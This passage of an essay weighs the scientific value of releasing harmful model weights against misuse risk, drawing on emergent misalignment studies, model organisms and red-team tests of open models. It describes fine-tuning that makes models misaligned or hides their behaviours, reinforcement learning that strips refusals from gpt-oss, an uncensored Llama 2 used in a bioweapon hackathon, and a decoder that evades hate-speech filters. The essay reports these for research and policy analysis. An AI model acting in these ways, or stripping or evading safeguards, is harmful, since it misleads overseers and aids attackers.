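A developer could instead publish the training data and code but withhold the weights, much as a biologist publishes a method but not the virus. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open models and provides a tool for reconstructing the exact order of their training data. *OLMo* (2024) describes another family, released with its training data, code, training logs and more than 500 intermediate versions. Both teams also published the final weights, but someone with enough computing power could train a similar model without them.

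Few people have the computing power to train a large model. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, and its public logbook shows that the team could not simply follow a set procedure. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When training became unstable, the researchers went back to an earlier point and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm, found that progress stalled, and switched back. Outsiders can see and criticise these decisions in the logbook. But a team that repeated the training would meet different failures and make its own decisions, so it would end up with a different model.

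Even a run without failures would not give identical weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over a long training run.

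Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this obstacle for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every calculation, which makes the calculations somewhat slower. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one, digit for digit. Checking every step would be too much for one machine, so the method relies on many volunteers who each check a few. This is meant to prove that the developer trained the model as described and did not secretly add data, such as a few documents that plant a hidden behaviour. But an auditor needs the weights from just before a step to replay it, so this kind of proof depends on publishing weights as well.

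Others can test most claims about training by training a similar model, without needing the original weights. A result that disappears when a different chip rounds the numbers differently is not very informative. Publishing only the recipe therefore lets others fairly check what a training method does, and for a model the size of OPT-175B it keeps the weights from nearly everyone who could not afford to train them.

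Withholding the weights of a small fine-tuned model protects much less, because repeating the training takes little compute. This is a problem for Kilcher, who also argued that the release added little to what was freely available. If a competent person could easily have repeated his training, anyone who wanted to check his result could have done the same and had little need for his weights.

### Vetted colleagues or the public

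Biologists routinely check one another's work without making samples public, because a few competent laboratories are enough to find out whether a result is real. A laboratory that wants to study a dangerous virus requests it from the scientists who have it or a collection that stores it, and for the worst pathogens it also needs government permission. The public can't get samples of the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but few people would call the reconstruction unscientific for that reason.

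The same should be true of models. Meta's two tests of OPT-175B show that a check can be useful without a public release. But both teams worked for Meta, which shows the weakness of private checks. An outside critic is more likely to look for faults the developer would prefer not to find, and a developer that chooses who gets access can exclude critics.

According to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI's programme offered researchers access to Codex only "for a limited period of time", and the company did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many it would accept. A biologist who cannot get a sample can sometimes rebuild the organism from its sequence, but a researcher whom OpenAI turned down had no comparable way to rebuild Codex.

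Sharing on request also protects weights less well than biological samples, because a recipient can post the weights online for anyone with a suitable computer to use, while passing on a vial gives it to only one more person, who needs a laboratory to use it. The developer can avoid this by letting researchers run tests on its own servers, but then they again depend on the developer to keep the model unchanged.

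Public release does not let everyone check a model. Dong and colleagues found that half of the open models in the papers they studied had 8 billion weights or fewer, and that a few institutions accounted for most of the use of models with more than 70 billion. Releasing a very large model publicly may therefore add fewer independent checkers than its download count suggests.

Checking a result requires lasting access that the developer can't withdraw from people whose findings it dislikes. The weights need not be public, but where nobody provides such access, public release may be the only way to get it. The argument for release is therefore strongest when other ways of providing access are badly run.

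### Whether the check is worth the harm

The value of a check depends on what people will do with the result. As Facchini notes, New York City has since July 2023 required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and an audit counts as evidence for up to a year. If the model behind a tool changes after the audit, applicants may face a bias that nobody has measured, so being able to test the exact model in use matters a lot. GPT-4chan's truthfulness mattered much less, since nobody was going to use it for medical advice.

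Once several independent teams have confirmed a score, another confirmation adds little, but each additional person who downloads the weights may misuse them. If checking results were the only reason to share weights, a developer would do best to share them with only enough researchers to settle whether the result holds.

If a model's main fault is rudeness, the harm may be small enough that the developer need not restrict who gets the weights. If a model could give serious help with a biological attack, confirming its test scores would not justify giving the weights to everyone, because vetted specialists could confirm them just as well. Publishing such a model requires a better reason than reproducibility, such as research that only a wider group could do, or evidence that the release would add little to what attackers already have.

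## What science gains from releasing harmful models

The scientific case for releasing a harmful model's weights depends on what other researchers can learn from them beyond what the published finding teaches. People who defend a release often cite what researchers can learn from the model, but they may mean what its makers learned by building it or what others learned from the publication, and neither requires releasing the weights.

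### Training hate speech detectors

Programs that detect hate speech tend to flag harmless sentences just because they mention a minority, and to miss hateful ones that contain no slurs. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write better training examples. They gave it lists of hateful or harmless sentences about a group and had it write more of the same kind. This produced 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half hateful and half harmless by design, and 98.2% contained no profanity or slurs.

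The team generated 14,174 of the statements with a decoder that combined GPT-3's probability for each next token with an existing detector's score for the sentence so far. Given hateful examples, the decoder favoured continuations that the detector rated harmless, and given harmless examples, it favoured those rated harmful. In a small test, the detector misclassified 26.4% of this decoder's sentences, compared with 16.8% of those from an ordinary decoder.

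The team then fine-tuned two detectors on the data and tested them on three collections of human-written text. Each score is how often a detector ranks a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. HateBERT improved from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the three collections. The other detector gained between 0.05 and 0.09. These are useful gains from noisy data (people judged only about two-thirds of the ordinary decoder's "hateful" sentences to be toxic), but a detector that scores 0.66 still makes many mistakes.

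Hartvigsen and colleagues did all this without GPT-3's weights. OpenAI's API gave them the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens, so their decoder had to choose among those. They published the statements, the code and the improved detectors. In The Gradient, Kurenkov listed four papers on generating hate speech for research, including this one, and noted that none came with a model trained to produce it. He acknowledged that having GPT-4chan could save researchers some time.

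Publishing without the weights was still risky, because the decoder is a method for getting hate speech past filters. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged this but thought that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away". Their case for publishing is good, because the people who run filters need to know how the filters fail, but it doesn't support releasing a hateful model.

### Adding 4chan posts to make a model less toxic

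Developers usually filter abusive text out of training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a mistake in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models, with a billion weights each, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from the 4chan archive that Kilcher had used. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models at each step.

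They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model as it writes to push it away from abuse. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for replies to ToxiGen prompts.

| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
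| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The figure of 2.6 overstates the method's success, because strong steering also made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage to either model's predictions. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% and then shrank.

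Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how a model represents concepts. If a model is trained on little abusive text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. Training on more examples makes the representation more distinct. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of one trained without them.

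The experiment is a good argument for making toxic models, though it covers only small ones. Developers can use the finding by changing their own training data, without needing anyone else's toxic weights. Other laboratories can check the finding without those weights, since the archive is public and each model took less than 12 hours to train on 16 chips. The experiment also gives developers a reason to be careful about release. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can omit it and use the untreated model, which is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

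### Emergent misalignment

The best case for releasing harmful weights comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow flaw causes harmful behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues, who coined the term, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that humans should be enslaved. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow data, so they need to know when a flaw in that data will affect the model's other behavior.

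OpenAI could look for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o because it had the weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. Among 2.1 million patterns of activity, they found one, the "toxic persona", that had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

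Outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but can't examine its weights. Betley's group released a misaligned version of an open model, Qwen-Coder, on Hugging Face, where its Emergent Misalignment page listed 563 downloads about two months later. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and shared both the models and the data. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it.

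### What other groups did with the models and the data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used six of Turner's models. The researchers ran random web text through each model and the version it was fine-tuned from, then averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. That difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

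This method requires the weights, but the model doesn't have to be harmful. It also worked on the study's other 27 models, which had harmless peculiarities, such as a love of cats or false beliefs about baking.

Several later groups used the data to make their own misaligned models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of Turner's three sets of bad advice. They then looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three models. Replacing the output of the top five with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. They measured this on only nine prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

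Making new models also exposed weaknesses in earlier findings. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

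Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also tested an earlier claim that misaligned models share an internal direction, which researchers could remove to repair them. They took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, but the second model got worse.

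The researchers would have struggled to learn any of this from a single released model, because they had to vary the training. For that they needed the data and an ordinary open-weight model to start from. Turner's weights could save others some work, but the training was cheap enough for a two-person team in Lahore to do.

### Shared test models and withheld ones

Shared weights are especially valuable for comparing methods of finding hidden faults. If every group made its own test models, a high score might just mean that the faults in those models were easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't reveal it when asked directly.

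Other releases provide matched pairs of models. In *em-bad_medical-narrow*, cds-jb released a Qwen model that gives unsafe medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. It serves as a control for a matching model whose misalignment extends beyond medical advice. A researcher who claims to have found the cause of this broader misalignment can check whether that cause is absent from the control. In the documentation, cds-jb tells people not to deploy the control model or act on its advice.

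A shared set of models can also mislead a whole field if they are all unrealistic in the same way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 61 models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tried to keep the quirk equally strong in each version. Inspection tools still found the quirk much more easily with some training methods than with others. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's output.

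A good test collection needs many models, and they are expensive to make, which is a good reason to share them. But the quirks in these models could hardly hurt anyone, though Szablewski and colleagues say researchers should repeat the work with behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception. Researchers can do much of the early testing on harmless models, and a developer who releases a more dangerous one should be able to explain what it adds.

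*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) states, in response to a checklist question about safeguards, that any models with a high risk of misuse "have not been and will not be publicly released". The researchers do share data, which they consider too narrow to pose a high risk. Releasing the data but not the models is sensible only if other people can't easily use the data to recreate the dangerous models.

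### The benefits of the bird flu studies

Supporters of the two H5N1 papers also claimed practical benefits that depended on publishing the details. If health agencies knew which mutations helped the virus spread between ferrets, they could look for those mutations in wild viruses and start work on vaccines sooner. They would need the list of mutations for this, but not a sample of the virus or most of the method.

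Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Alison Galvani, of Yale, disputed these benefits in *PLOS Medicine* in 2014. They argued that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of mutations from one strain may be a poor guide to another. They also thought surveillance was too patchy and slow for such a list to be much use, and that scientists could develop vaccines without creating dangerous new viruses. They recommended safer work, such as experiments on single viral proteins. The six NSABB members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper had raised similar doubts about surveillance.

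In 2016 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific completed an assessment of gain-of-function research for the US government. Gryphon found that the results of such research helped officials judge which animal flu viruses posed the greatest threat, but that gaps in surveillance and the difficulty of predicting a virus's behaviour from its genes limited the benefit. These findings support a more modest claim than supporters made in 2012, because the mutations are one clue among several and aren't enough on their own to signal a threat.

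The case for publishing findings about models is stronger than it was for H5N1 because the findings are easier to use. A developer who learns that a kind of training causes misalignment can change the training at once, while a health agency that learns of a dangerous mutation still has to find it in birds. This argument applies more to publishing the findings and data than to releasing the harmful weights.

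### Open weights and safety research outside companies

Some arguments for release apply to open weights in general. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open weights help safety research and make it easier for outsiders to detect flaws. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories. The company had just released two open-weight models, so it has a stake in the argument.

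Research on emergent misalignment gives this argument some solid support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's kind of analysis on four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and also found patterns that controlled the misalignment. Strengthening one of these patterns in a Google model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. Without open weights, researchers would have had only OpenAI's account of a model that nobody else could inspect.

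The models that made this possible were ordinary ones that their makers had trained to be helpful. They count as harmful only because other people can easily make them so. The scientific case for releasing such models is strong, and much stronger than the case for releasing models that their makers have already trained to do harm.

Model size can matter a great deal in this work, although the 4chan study used models with a billion weights and Haseeb and Tahir used three billion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights, so a laboratory with only small models might have concluded that the effect didn't exist.

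The type of training data matters too. Vetter and colleagues used bad medical, legal and security advice instead of insecure code, and produced misalignment in all four of their models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. Small models are therefore enough for many experiments on why misalignment spreads, but researchers need large ones to find out whether the results hold at the size that companies deploy.

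Schreiber and Goldstein also show that researchers can do less when they have to work through a company's service. With the open models, they could save a copy every few steps and see when the misalignment began. It usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven runs where misalignment occurred, they could have stopped in time and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI doesn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, so they could only fine-tune it more gently, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

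Companies could narrow this gap by giving researchers better access. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers that possibility in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He values open weights because outsiders can fine-tune them freely, use versions that don't refuse and study their internals. He thinks these benefits, together with greater public awareness of what AI can do, probably justify releasing even models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, although he expects such releases to kill many people. He accepts this tradeoff because he puts the chance of AI taking over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would be very valuable.

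This is the most ambitious claim about the scientific value of open weights, and it has the least evidence. Greenblatt estimates the number of deaths but not how much the extra research would reduce the risk, and he is unsure enough that he won't campaign for such releases. He also says the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

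## Whether releasing weights adds to misuse

Greenblatt expects some open-weight releases to cause many deaths but thinks the research they enable may justify them. The number of deaths attributable to a release depends on what attackers could have done without it. Kilcher relied on the same comparison when he defended GPT-4chan.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much an open model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

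### Marginal risk as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues describe marginal risk in words, but a formula makes the parts easier to see:

marginal risk = n × Δp × h × T − D

- n is the number of attempts at misuse each month that use the released model
- Δp is the rise in the chance that an attempt succeeds
- h is the harm that a successful attempt does
- T is the number of months until an equivalent model would be available anyway
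- D is the harm that defenders prevent in those months because of the release

If nobody would have made an attempt without the release, its earlier chance of success counts as zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Fraudsters send 1,000 fake letters from banks each month, 2% of the letters work, and each victim loses $2,000, so 20 victims lose $40,000 a month. A developer then releases a chat model that writes better letters, and the success rate rises to 2.5%, which adds 5 victims a month. Newcomers use the model to send another 200 letters a month, which adds 5 more. The release costs the public an extra $20,000 a month. If an equally good model would have appeared six months later anyway, the total is $120,000. Banks use the released model to build a filter that prevents $70,000 of losses in those six months, so the marginal risk is $50,000.

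Half of the added loss in this example comes from the newcomers, whose number is the hardest figure to estimate in practice because they haven't done anything yet. For rare disasters, the difficulty is that the change in risk can be too small to measure. A release that added a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic killing ten million people would add ten expected deaths, but no experiment could detect the change.

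Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps: name the attacker and method, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found all of them incomplete except one on child sexual abuse imagery. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models add risk.

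In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked intimate images of real people, because open image models let people without technical skill make pictures of a particular person, and this had already hurt people.

The paper's authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which release or host open models, so they had some interest in where the burden of proof falls. Asking for evidence of added harm is reasonable when a developer can reverse a mistake, but a developer cannot recall released weights, so the evidence may come too late to act on.

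### Small additions that compound

If five developers release models one after another, and each release adds 3% to the risk that existed just before it, the risk ends up about 16% higher than it was before the first release (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16). After 24 such releases the risk has doubled, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 3%.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn, in discussing their own release, that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a dangerous level without any single large step. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

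A developer can compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do with a search engine in 2022, as well as with the latest rival. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Zhang notes that marginal risk is only comparable between developers if they share a baseline, and that agreeing on one is often difficult. A developer that chooses its own baseline has an incentive to pick the most dangerous model already in circulation.

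### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The last term in the formula, the harm that defenders prevent, varies greatly between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discussed this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back for most of 2019. Researchers who wanted full release borrowed arguments from computer security, where people usually publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

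In their account, a publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it otherwise. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. An original insight mainly helps experts, while weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

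Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, if it leads more people to work on a remedy, and if a remedy exists that defenders can put in place without excessive burden. Whether these conditions hold depends on whether the danger is a software flaw, a hateful chat model or a pathogen.

| | Software flaw | Hateful chat model | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Often little, since others can find the flaw | Cheap abuse in bulk, for people who can't train a model | A method that few could work out |
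| Whether a remedy exists | Usually a patch, within weeks | Partly, by detecting and removing posts | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine |
| How the remedy spreads | Automatic updates | Site by site, with mistakes | Slowly, person by person |

Publishing a flaw works well for software because a patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users over the internet. It works less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher described how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks on every door, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

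Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about machine-written text also applies to hate speech, though they don't treat it as a separate case. Misuse of AI often exploits a social habit that people have good reasons to keep. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. Flooding a forum with abuse from a bot exploits the habit of letting strangers join in without proving who they are. A forum can require identification, but then it loses the people who had good reasons to stay anonymous.

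People who favour release usually point to detection, because a released model can help train detectors. But it can also help people evade them. The developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news, found that when they used their detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them. Large platforms also have their own AI researchers and could probably build what they need without the release. However, one abusive post does much less harm than an epidemic, and a moderator can delete it. So even if publication favours the attacker in both fields, they may not need the same restrictions.

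Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a simpler remedy for unintended abuse: delaying publication until someone has fixed the model. This would work for a chatbot that insults its users, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants a model to produce insults.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out benefits such as scientific progress, so this isn't a verdict on whether to publish. The paper's contrast between AI research and software flaws has become less clear since 2020, because chat models now help people find software flaws. Disclosing a single flaw lets the vendor patch it, but releasing such a model gives people a tool for finding many, and defenders have to find and patch them before attackers use them.

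### The 1918 influenza hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on open models and biological weapons. In the experiment, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, 17 people had one to three hours to play a bioterrorist who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none did research on viruses. The team chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it, so a real attacker would probably fail to start a pandemic.

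The participants could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion weights. One was Meta's own chat version, and the other, which the team called "Spicy", was a version that a developer had fine-tuned to answer anything and the team had trained further on virology papers. The participants had to state their murderous purpose openly. This rule was meant to ensure that even Llama 2's imperfect refusal training would detect such requests, so that the chat version could stand in for a future model with reliable safeguards. Only 11 of the 17 participants kept closely to the rule.

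Meta's version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close. Several concluded that someone with suitable laboratory skills could manage it. The model's invented references also wasted participants' time. The extra training on virology made no appreciable difference.

Kapoor and colleagues object that the experiment did not compare the model with what people could find on the internet, which is a serious gap. The experiment compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it measured the effect of removing the safeguards. The team would also have needed a group with only a search engine to measure how much the model added to existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that made this comparison and found no significant increase in access to the relevant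 information.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was available elsewhere. They claimed only that a model gathers and explains it quickly, and they argued that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". Enemark said much the same about scientific papers. The reply is plausible, but calling the model quick implies a comparison with other methods, and the study could have measured how much time the model saved by including a group that used a search engine instead.

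The hackathon and the two studies provide little evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Llama 2. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A good score on troubleshooting questions doesn't prove that a novice could carry out the work, but it weakens the argument that a model only repeats what is on the internet.

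### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train a finished model much further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained it on biology problems and to browse the web better, since browsing had improved earlier models' scores on biology tests. They trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles.

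The hostile training clearly raised the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was a single point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

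The hostile version, however, generally did better than other open models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their conclusion and Zhang's summary of the result both omit the word "small". OpenAI therefore expected that the release might add some biorisk capability, judged the amount acceptable and released the model.

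That judgement depends on the choice of baseline. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most that someone might get from the hosted model with clever prompts. An attacker using o3 has to keep getting past OpenAI's safeguards, while one who downloads gpt-oss can remove its refusals entirely. Other open models are the fairer comparison, but the researchers probably overstated what gpt-oss added to them because they did not give those models the hostile training they gave gpt-oss. They also warn that the results are noisy and that most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

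For hacking, the extra training barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

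The method improves on testing only the version of a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Its result applies to one model in August 2025, and OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones in time gives a rough estimate of T. If the company with the best closed model released its weights today, the public would have a model that capable sooner by about the length of that lag. Releasing a model no better than the best open one would not give the public greater capability any sooner, at least in overall ability.

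The most careful estimate for hacking comes from the AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The institute matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

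On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In those attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran few of them and nobody was defending the networks.

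A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable in these simulations. It occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times.

The gap may widen. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and the institute doesn't predict when open models will match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later test by the British institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with attacks without refusing. It beat GLM-5.2 and did better than any earlier open model, but remained well behind the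 leading American ones.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap between open-weight and closed models across all subjects at four to eight months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety. The safety gap matters most for casual misuse, since better safeguards would delay a determined attacker only slightly.

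Even a gap of a few months helps, because it gives organisations with access to the best closed models time to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. It helps less against abuse or petty fraud, because older open models are already good enough for both.

### What recorded misuse can show

Bengio and colleagues describe criminal use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how often it happens and how much harm it does remain limited. For openly released chat models, the clearest evidence is still 10a Labs' count of malicious applications built around uncensored models. The count doesn't show how many victims there were, or whether the people behind the applications would have done the same with other tools.

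The record of misuse also covers hosted models better than released ones. OpenAI can read what its users type, and it has published reports of attackers using its hosted models for phishing and hacking. Nobody monitors a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, so its use becomes known only if the police seize the machine or the criminal boasts about it. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse when it released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, but by the end anyone could run the model in private, where OpenAI could not see how it was used.

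Incident counts are therefore poor evidence that open models are safer than hosted ones or that they add little to misuse. Better evidence would come from comparing a type of fraud before and after a major release, or from asking convicted fraudsters which tools they used and what they used before.

### Who is delayed when one developer withholds

The formula treats attackers as one group and defenders as another, but some people in each group will get a comparable model sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. A government agency or a rich criminal group that can't download a model may steal it, copy its behaviour by training on its answers, or find a foreign substitute. A small hospital's security team may have none of these options, so withholding the weights could delay the hospital more than the attackers.

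Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members find a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. After t years, the share still without a substitute is e^(−λt), and a release would have given only these members something new. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting. If the model is equally useful to both, the release adds more to defence.

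The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, 82% of attackers and only 22% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. A third group, the opportunists, would misuse a model if they could easily download it but wouldn't look for a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so a release gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise lack.

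Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with almost none. In this analysis, safeguards that experts can remove are still useful because they deter some opportunists. A head start for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If, on average, defenders need two years and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time.

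To see which policy does best, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions for illustration and didn't estimate them from data, so these figures aren't probabilities. When the ranges were wider, permanent control did best almost as often as release with safeguards.

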